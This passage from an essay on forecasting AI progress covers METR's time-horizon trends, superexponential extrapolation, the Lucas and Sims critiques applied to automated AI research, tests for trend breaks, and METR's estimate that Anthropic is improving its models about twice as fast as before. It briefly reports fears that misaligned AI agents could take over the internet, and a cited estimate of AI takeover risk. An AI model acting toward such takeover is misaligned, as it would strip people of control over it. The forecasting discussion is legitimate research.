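The meaning of a year-long horizon is less clear. In a note on the method's limits, METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's data couldn't show which, because none of its tasks involved several exchanges with a person.

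Other simple extrapolations made in November 2026 gave similar dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives July to September 2027. Extending the degree to which AI has automated Anthropic's research tasks gives late 2027, and extending the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

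Lifland and colleagues' three calculations all leave out any further speedup from automation. The data have obvious weaknesses, and staff may well overstate how much AI helps them. Still, a forecaster can end up expecting AI to take over AI research within two years without assuming that the feedback loop will strengthen.

### Curves that already accelerate

The fitted curve may itself be superexponential. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday*, in which they fitted a curve to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

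N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here *N* is the population and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population doubles roughly whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes about 50 and the one after that about 25. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date, in this case 13 November 2026.

The formula was fairly accurate for thirty years. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. But it gives 27 billion for 2020, when the actual population was about 7.8 billion. Population growth had peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed as families chose to have fewer children.

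Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits the history of world output with a series of eras of steady growth, each much faster than the last. In one version of the fit, output doubles every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. The switch to farming made growth about 246 times faster, and the switch to industry made it about 144 times faster again. A third switch of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. But two switches are very little evidence about a third, and Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" one within a century.

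David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, models world output since 10,000 BC and includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures. In the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a prediction that output will become infinite, and notes that growth in recent decades has been slower than the fitted path implies.

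All three fits depend on poor data. World population figures for dates like 5000 BC are guesses, and estimates of ancient output mostly multiply a guessed population by a guessed income. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too unreliable to establish a steady acceleration. In his view, a long period of slow growth followed by a single industrial revolution could explain the record about as well as steady acceleration does.

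The hyperbola also has a proposed causal explanation. More people have more ideas, which produce more food, which supports more people. That loop broke when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children. AI could restore it, because a company that earns more from AI can buy chips and run more copies. The historical curves are poor evidence about dates, and von Foerster's has now failed outright. But projecting them forward is pure extrapolation, and it predicts a more extreme future than most mechanistic models do.

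### Must time horizons become infinite?

Some forecasters expect the same shape in time horizons. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. METR's note accepts that there is "a good argument" for this.

However, the argument has a gap, because METR's horizon depends on how often AI succeeds, without comparing that to how often people do. If people fail at 90% of ten-year projects and AI fails at 70%, AI outperforms people, but its 50% horizon is still shorter than ten years. The argument works for a horizon defined relative to human success rates, but METR doesn't plot one.

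Even an infinite horizon wouldn't require infinite ability. Suppose an AI always succeeds on 88% of one-hour tasks, but gets better at keeping long projects on track, so that β, the steepness of METR's fitted curve, keeps halving:

| β | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on 100-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 88% | 16% | 12 hours |
| 0.4 | 88% | 54% | 148 hours |
| 0.2 | 88% | 75% | 11 years of work |
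| 0.1 | 88% | 82% | about 240,000 years of work |

*A year of work is 2,000 hours.*

The horizon grows explosively while success on 100-hour tasks levels off. Horizons could therefore grow rapidly towards infinity during fairly ordinary progress, so a forecaster can't infer a takeoff directly from them.

The argument also doesn't show when the trend will bend. METR's main reply is that the AI Futures Model depends heavily on how superexponential the growth will be, and there is little data on that. Changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to do all of a company's coding from 2028 to 2050.

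Measurements of two models, one from late 2025 and one from early 2026, illustrate how loose the constraint is. Cotra's figures of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, imply a doubling time of two months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that, even if the Opus 4.5 figure were exact, the doubling time could be anything from three weeks to more than a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes doublings of roughly 3.5 months in 2025 followed by this big but unreliable jump. Either an accelerating trend or a steady one with an unusually good model at the end would produce that pattern.

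The argument is a good reason to give accelerating curves some weight. It is almost no help in choosing one.

### Smooth inputs and sudden effects

An input can improve steadily while its effect arrives nearly all at once. Suppose a research project has ten steps, each of which takes a person one day. Every year, AI learns to do one more step, and it does each step it has learned in a hundredth of a day.

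| Steps AI can do | Days per project | Projects finished in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.05 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 48 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

Output grows about ninefold over the first nine years and then another elevenfold in the tenth, even though AI learns one new step each year.

Falling prices can have the same effect. Suppose AI can already do the last step but costs eight times a person's wage, and that cost halves every six months. For 18 months the company keeps employing the person, and its output doesn't change. Then AI becomes cheaper than the person and output jumps, even though the cost of AI fell at a steady rate throughout.

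Reliability works similarly. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging or hard to spot. On a METR-style curve with a β of 0.86, AI reaches 98% on tasks about 1/92 as long as its 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, AI reaches 98% on a given kind of task about two years after it first succeeds half the time. People have to check all of its work on that kind of task until it reaches 98%, when they can stop. The two-year figure is rough because METR's tasks can't measure success rates that high.

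Across the whole economy, many of these jumps should average out, because different tasks pass their thresholds at different times. AI research is more exposed to a sudden jump, because a few companies do most of the leading work and may all be held back by the same missing skill in their AI systems, such as judging which experiments are worth running. An extrapolator can prepare for such a jump by tracking the input and marking the threshold on the chart, but deciding where the threshold lies requires a mechanistic model of the process.

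### Extending the acceleration

Forecasters can extrapolate a growth rate as well as a level. Cotra did this in November 2026 and concluded that, if the recent acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. She then estimates a tenfold uplift, attributing the change to better algorithms, and assumes by default that uplift will keep rising as AI improves.

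That default requires large increases in labour, because her estimate gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If compute stays on its old trend, each further doubling of the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour. A tenfold uplift to labour would have to rise to 40-fold for the first doubling and 160-fold for the second, and higher still once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

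A simplified calculation shows how compounding can lead to a figure of about a year. Measure progress in years of the old trend, and suppose that the pace rose smoothly from one to two over the past 12 months. Suppose also that each doubling of the pace requires the same amount of progress. AI now makes that progress twice as fast, so the next doubling takes six months, the one after takes three, and so on:

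6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

The same history supports much slower forecasts, depending on what the forecaster holds constant:

| Held constant | Progress over the next 12 months, in years of the old trend |
|---|---|
| The old pace | 1 |
| The current pace | 2 |
| The time the pace takes to double | 2.9 |
| The progress needed to double the pace | No limit |

In the last row, five years' worth of progress arrives after about 11 months, and ten years' worth arrives less than a month later. The predicted date of superintelligence therefore barely depends on how much progress it requires. The superexponential curve behind *AI 2027* had the same problem. The series would break down before its end anyway, because retraining takes time.

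The date does depend on the size of the acceleration. If the pace has risen by a factor *f* over the past year, it becomes infinite in 1/(*f* − 1) years under this assumption. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which gives a range of 40 months down to six. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of 1.7 to AI, which gives 17 months. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

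A single rise in pace also doesn't show that the pace is still rising. If progress sped up a year ago and has been steady since, it isn't compounding, and a forecast should extend the current pace. Lifland and colleagues look instead for compounding in the uplift from each additional ECI point, which they infer must have been growing recently. Extending that growth in a straight line puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July and December 2027, depending on how much automation there was a year earlier.

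Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, has moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards on a fixed stock of chips (the *r* > 1 condition). He thinks a doubling of pace without a compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views of how much scarce compute limits research. Scarce compute could still slow research later, though, and some better algorithms may emerge only when developers train at larger scales. Davidson also thinks that part of the speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning. That would strengthen the feedback loop, because each unit of research effort would produce more progress.

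Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the final step, from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. METR studied the automation of AI research, but the final step may depend on collecting data in other fields, and METR's report has no evidence about that. Cotra's calculation is best read as showing what follows if one recent change continues in a particular way. I would put much more weight on its conclusion if a second year of data showed the pace doubling again in less time.

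### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano, long the leading defender of continuity, now thinks progress could be very rapid very soon. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI developers do not slow down. He described superintelligence as systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that he pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

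This view is consistent with his belief that progress is continuous. In his earlier account of gradual progress, AI at some point doubles the speed of the field, then doubles it again perhaps six months later and a third time three months after that. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the later doublings would also happen within a year of the first. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic may have reached the first doubling.

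The forecast is harder to reconcile with Christiano's expectation that weaker systems would transform the economy first. World output was still growing by about 3% a year. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and output doubled over the following year, there would have been no time for a complete four-year doubling of output beforehand, and takeoff would be fast by his test. It could still count as slow if the need to build factories and power stations delayed the one-year doubling until several years after superintelligence arrived.

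## Whether past trends still apply once AI does the research

Extending a trend, or even its acceleration, works only if whatever produced the past data keeps operating in the same way. Economists argued over this assumption in the 1970s. The best-known argument from that dispute is the Lucas critique, and people who distrust AI extrapolations often use its name for a broader argument.

### The trade-off between inflation and unemployment

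For much of the twentieth century, unemployment tended to be low when prices were rising fast. Economists call this relationship the Phillips curve. By the early 1970s, large statistical models of the economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that simulations with these models gave no useful information about what such a policy would do, even though the models were good at short-term forecasting.

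He imagined sellers who can see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When their own price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or whether all prices are going up. They assume some of each, so they produce and hire a little more. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output above trend = *s* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

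Suppose *s* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. In a year when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend and more people have jobs. A statistician who plots output against inflation for many such years will find a reliable relationship. If the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, sellers come to expect 4%, the difference in brackets falls to zero, output returns to its trend, and the extra jobs disappear even though inflation is still 4%.

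The strength of the response, *s*, can also change. It depends on the share of unexpected price variation that is specific to individual products. If that share is half, sellers treat half of any surprise as a sign of real demand. A policy that makes general inflation more erratic might reduce the share to a quarter, and the same surprise would then have half the effect.

Lucas concluded that because the equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies they expect, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Fitting past data more closely does not solve this problem, because even a line that was exactly right under the old policy may be wrong under a new one.

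He objected much less to short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors, which works well if the underlying relationships drift slowly. But drift that hardly affects a one-year forecast can make a ten-year forecast badly wrong. Suppose time horizons double three times in a typical year, and the number of doublings per year drifts at random, usually by about 0.3 from one year to the next. A forecaster who extends the latest rate will typically be wrong by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 4.7 after five and 59 after ten.

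### Breaks with other causes

A structural break is any lasting change in the process that generates a data series. The Lucas critique concerns breaks that happen because people change their behaviour in response to new rules or rules they expect. Lucas notes that new technology can also change the process, but treats that as a separate source of drift.

When AI takes over research from people, the main change is in the technology of research. Most of what AI forecasters call the Lucas critique is therefore an argument from a structural break, and it would apply even if nobody published forecasts. Lucas's own mechanism matters when companies and governments change course in response to forecasts.

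### The argument applied to AI research

The structural-break argument has three premises:

1. Past AI progress depended on how fast human research effort grew.
2. Automation changes what determines the growth of research effort.
3. The rate of progress depends on the growth of research effort.

If all three are true, the old rate of progress should say little about the rate after automation.

The third premise follows from the growth equation for the feedback loop. When software improves at a steady rate, that equation gives:

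growth rate of software = *r* × growth rate of research effort

With *r* at 1.2 and effort growing by 25% a year, software improves by 30% a year. The trend therefore depends as much on hiring as on algorithms. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows as fast as the software improves, regardless of hiring.

The first premise is only partly true, because human researchers were never the only input. In the 2024 estimates, chips account for 59% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 41%, measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add. Automating research wouldn't directly change the contribution from chips. If algorithmic progress became three times as fast while spending on chips stayed on trend, effective compute would grow about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the algorithmic progress also came from having more compute for experiments,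 so human effort accounts for less than 41% of the growth.

As for the second premise, automation could change the source of research effort without changing its growth. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may just be the next step needed to maintain the current pace. Companies can't increase their human research staff by 25% a year indefinitely, because they will run out of able people. If hiring stopped and AI supplied the same 25% annual growth, the trend would continue unchanged, even though its cause would be completely different.

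This could happen for a few years, but it would be a coincidence if it lasted. Companies can add AI labour as fast as they can buy chips or make their models cheaper to run, and there is no reason for either rate to match the workforce's past growth. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the change has already begun. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

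Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. Past data does contain information about what happens once AI does the research, though a forecaster can't get it by extending the trend line. Suppose software has improved by 30% a year. If research effort grew by 25% a year over the same period, *r* is 1.2 and a fully automated loop would accelerate. If effort grew by 50%, *r* is 0.6 and the loop would slow down. A forecaster can't distinguish these cases from the software trend alone, but can by also using a record of research effort, provided that *r* stays the same when AI does the research.

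The argument is a reason to distrust the old trend line, but not to expect faster progress, since the line after a break could be steeper or flatter.

### How much the trend would bend first

Gradualists reply that if AI takes over research gradually, progress should depart slightly from the trend before the trend stops holding altogether, and a forecaster who keeps refitting the trend to new data will notice.

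A simple calculation shows how much warning the bend in the trend might provide. It assumes that uplift starts at 1.1, meaning that AI makes researchers 10% more productive, and that the gain doubles every year. It also assumes that λ (how much extra effort helps) is 0.6, that algorithms account for 41% of overall progress, and that there is no shortage of compute for experiments.

| Year | Uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
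|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.37 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 3.32 | 1.95 |

*A pace of 1 is the old trend.*

After three years, researchers get 80% more done, but overall progress is only 17% faster than the old trend, a difference that ordinary variation between models could easily hide. After six years, overall progress is almost twice as fast as the old trend. The gradualists are right that the curve bends first, but most of the speedup comes late. Someone tracking uplift would have noticed the change years before someone tracking only the capability trend.

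If the gain doubled every three months instead, the whole progression in the table would take 18 months. The reply therefore depends on automation being slow as well as gradual.

### Trends that continued through changes of method

Another reply is that long trends have already continued through large changes in how people work. Moore's law is the usual example, since chipmakers replaced their materials, machines and designs many times while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling.

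However, Moore's law continued partly because it was famous. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believes it will fall behind its competitors if it doesn't keep to the trend. The American chip industry based its technology roadmaps on the law, so firms and their suppliers could plan around the same dates. When a doubling became harder, they spent more to achieve it.

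When companies share a target for progress, there is good reason to expect the trend to last as long as meeting the target takes great effort. AI companies watch each other's releases and plan their spending to keep up. But a trend set by a shared target is weak evidence of how fast progress could go, because a company whose automated researchers could easily beat the target would have no reason to stick to it.

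Examples like Moore's law are also a biased sample, since people remember the trends that lasted. In AI, by contrast, the doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from about seven months to under four while companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Horizons kept growing exponentially, but a forecast based on the old doubling time would have badly underestimated them, even though people were still directing the research.

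### Feedback-loop models rely on the same past

Extrapolators can also reply that their critics' feedback-loop models have the same problem. Nobody has observed fully automated research, so modellers have to estimate the numbers in these models from human-era data or guess them.

Christopher Sims's *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) made a similar attack on the large economic models of its day. Their builders claimed to separate different causes, such as the behaviour of buyers and sellers. To do this, a modeller has to find something that affects only one side of the market. For example, a frost in Brazil reduces the supply of coffee but doesn't change Americans' taste for it, so a modeller might use frosts to measure how buyers respond to price. But buyers who read about the frost may stock up before the price rises, which changes demand too. Sims thought most of the assumptions behind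 the large models failed in this way, and called the claims to have separated the causes "incredible".

Modellers of AI research face the same difficulty with labour and compute. To measure how much each contributes, they would like to see one change while the other stays fixed. In practice, a company that expects rapid progress hires more researchers and buys more chips at the same time. Suppose that research labour has doubled every year, compute for experiments has quadrupled every year, and the pace of research is proportional to:

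labour^*a* × compute^*b*

In a simple model, the pace of research is proportional to labour^*a* × compute^*b*. If labour doubles and compute quadruples every year, the pace doubles every year when *a* + 2*b* = 1. Both *a* = 0.6 with *b* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.2 with *b* = 0.4 fit this pattern exactly. If automation then increased labour a hundredfold while compute stayed fixed, research would become about 16 times as fast with the first pair of values and 2.5 times as fast with the second. More data from before automation would not help determine which pair is right, as long as labour and compute kept growing in the same proportions.

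Sims gives an example of a firm whose forecast of next year's demand never changes, so it always hires the same amount. Nobody can learn from its records how it would respond to a different forecast. The history of AI has a similar gap, because it includes no period in which research labour rose enormously and the stock of chips did not. Researchers would learn most from such a period.

His remedy was to drop the doubtful assumptions, let every variable depend on the past values of all the others, and estimate everything from the data. His example had six variables, so with four past values of each, every equation would have 24 coefficients to estimate. METR's time-horizon series had eleven points when the AI Futures Project built its first forecast. Economists have decades of quarterly figures, so they can use this approach far more easily than AI forecasters can.

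But Sims argued that the big models could still be useful, because a model fitted to history can forecast well even if its account of the causes is wrong. False assumptions can improve a large model's forecasts by stopping it from fitting noise. The accuracy of the forecasts depends mainly on whether future changes resemble past ones. If a government has often raised and lowered a tax on a product, an economist can predict the effect of another change from the record alone. If nobody has ever taxed the product, the economist has to know how buyers and sellers would each respond.

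Extrapolation should handle a somewhat better coding assistant or another year of growth in training compute reasonably well, because each is like another change in a familiar tax. Full automation is more like a tax that nobody has tried, so a forecaster needs a causal model, even though past data can't supply all its numbers. Sims conceded a similar point to Lucas, accepting that choosing between entirely different policy regimes requires a model of how people's expectations would change.

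The objection therefore gives reason to doubt the precise forecasts of feedback-loop models, but it doesn't make the old trend more reliable. Modellers can at least vary the uncertain numbers and see how much the forecast changes. Anyone who extends the old trend through full automation is implicitly assuming particular values for those numbers, usually without knowing what they are.

### Companies and governments react to forecasts

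Lucas's own mechanism applies when the people who produce a trend change their behaviour because of where they think it is heading. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. A forecast of dangerously fast progress can also lead people to slow development.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They based this request on a forecast that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then outpace people's ability to control them. In his September essay, Amodei also argued from a forecast. He worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents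 could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and he proposed slowing down before then.

On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident prompted the decision. The delay moves the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving future models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,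 considers this hopelessly inadequate.

A forecaster who had only the trend data could not have predicted any of these decisions, but their direct effects may be small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's own model to estimate how much these decisions would postpone later milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Both also consider the longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require.

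| Change | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
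| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

*The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers observe them throughout takeoff.*

The delays are short partly because researchers can keep working during them with the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is a little too low. These figures all come from a feedback-loop model, so they are only as reliable as its inputs.

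A single company's slowdown also affects its own trend more than the industry's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic falls behind, a rival's next model may set the record instead. The trend in the best available model's scores would then barely change, while a line fitted to Anthropic's earlier scores would overestimate its later ones.

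Government rules could change the trend much more. Amodei has called for government power to block the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay). If such a rule depended on a benchmark, developers would have a reason to keep their scores below the threshold, or to improve abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. New scores would then no longer be comparable with those in the past data.

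The timing of a rule also matters, because people act on what they expect. Lucas roughly estimated that a tax credit for buying equipment stimulates about seven times as much investment when companies expect it to be brief as when they expect it to be permanent, because they rush to buy while it lasts. Similarly, a company that expects a limit on training next year has a reason to start its largest run now, so the expectation of regulation could speed up AI progress before the regulation takes effect and slows it.

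He concluded that outsiders can hope to predict how people will respond to a rule only if everyone knows and understands it. A waiting period written into law would be such a rule, and forecasters could include it in their models. They have little hope of predicting a company's one-off decisions. They can at best state their assumptions about them, as Christiano did when he made his forecast of superintelligence conditional on developers not slowing down.

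### Testing for a break

Statisticians have formal tests for whether a trend has changed. The best known comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. The forecaster picks a date, fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the points before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

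F = ((*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*) / ((*S*₁ + *S*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*))

*S* is the sum of squared errors around the single line, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, *n* is the number of points, and *k* is the number of values that define each line (two for a straight line). Suppose a forecaster has 12 models, with *S* = 3.0 and *S*₁ + *S*₂ = 1.6. Then *F* is 0.7 divided by 0.2, or 3.5. With so few points, *F* has to exceed about 4.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the forecaster can't rule out chance even though the second line removes almost half the error.

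The test also assumes the forecaster chose the date before looking at the data. Anyone who tries every date and reports the strongest result will find "breaks" in noise. Statisticians correct for this by raising the threshold, from about 3 to about 6 for a straight line fitted to a long series.

In 1989 Pierre Perron pointed out the opposite mistake, overlooking a real break. A series that follows one steady trend, changes once and then follows another can look as if it has no stable trend. Perron allowed for two breaks in American economic data, the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973, and concluded that most of the series he studied otherwise followed steady trends. One break in AI progress wouldn't make extrapolation useless, since a new steady trend might follow. But Perron had decades of data and knew the history, and critics still objected that he had chosen his dates with hindsight.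 AI forecasters have less to go on, because they want to detect a break that may have happened only a few months ago.

Suppose time horizons have been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. If automation makes progress 1.7 times as fast for the last six months of the year, the year contains about four doublings instead of three, and horizons grow about 17-fold. The speedup roughly doubles the final horizon. This is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model in either direction, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes true horizons up to 2.3 times lower than the estimate and up to 5.5 times higher.

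| Months since the pace rose | Growth at the old pace | Growth at 1.7 times the pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 2.1 |
| 9 | 4.8-fold | 14-fold | 3.0 |
| 12 | 8-fold | 34-fold | 4.3 |
| 18 | 23-fold | 200-fold | 8.9 |

The ratio doesn't exceed 5.5 until 14 months after the change. A forecaster with measurements of many models can detect the change sooner, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose METR measured one new model a month, each with an independent error as large as the Opus 4.6 interval implies. With only the one year of data, a test at the 5% level would detect the faster pace about one time in ten, even if the forecaster knew exactly when to look for the change. If a longer record had established the old trend precisely, the chance of detection would be a little under half six months after the change and about three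 in four after eight months. By then, time horizons would have grown more than tenfold since the change.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the change from that single year, METR would need to reduce the typical error on each model from a factor of about 1.9 to about 1.16. The longer tasks it introduced in November 2026 should reduce the error for the strongest models. But switching tasks while a break in the trend may be under way makes it harder to tell whether a change in the results comes from AI or from the new tasks.

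Forecasters can avoid some of this delay by measuring the suspected cause of a change in the trend as well as the trend itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should revise any plan that assumes slow progress. Companies could measure that share directly, without waiting for a year of new models to show whether the trend has changed.

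## Whether AI progress is already running ahead of its old trend

METR tried to measure both the trend and its cause at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment is the best evidence so far that AI progress is running ahead of its old trend, but most of the evidence that persuaded METR is still secret.

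### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's scores on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's 95% interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried other reasonable ways of handling the data. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements.

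When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A small understatement would be enough to account for the difference. For example, if AECI rose by 24 points in the 19 months to October 2025 and by 29 points in the following year, the monthly rate increased by a factor of 1.9. But if the October 2025 score was four points too low, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace, the true gains were 28 and 25 points, and the factor falls to 1.4.

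METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as the old trend and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.72 times that trend.

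Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, and it notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement is somewhat more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

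Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought a true figure above two was plausible. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. These estimates draw on much of the same internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

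The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low catastrophic risk.

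### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift comes from METR's doubling. Two equations show which assumptions it depends on:

overall pace = *c* + (1 − *c*) × algorithmic pace

algorithmic pace = *U*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

Both paces are multiples of the old trend. *c* is the share of the old progress that came from training compute, which is assumed to stay on trend. *U* is the uplift, *C* is the compute available for experiments as a multiple of its old trend, and *a* is the weight of labour relative to compute.

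If *c* is 0.5, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If labour and compute have equal weight and experiment compute stays on trend, the uplift must be 3², or 9, which is the top of Cotra's initial range of four to nine.

| Overall pace due to AI | Training compute's share (*c*) | Labour's weight (*a*) | Experiment compute (*C*) | Algorithmic pace | Uplift needed |
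|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | On trend | 3.0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.5 | On trend | 3.4 | 12 |
| 1.72 | 0.59 | 0.5 | On trend | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 1.72 | 0.59 | 0.55 | On trend | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 1.72 | 0.59 | 0.55 | Twice the trend | 2.8 | 3.6 |
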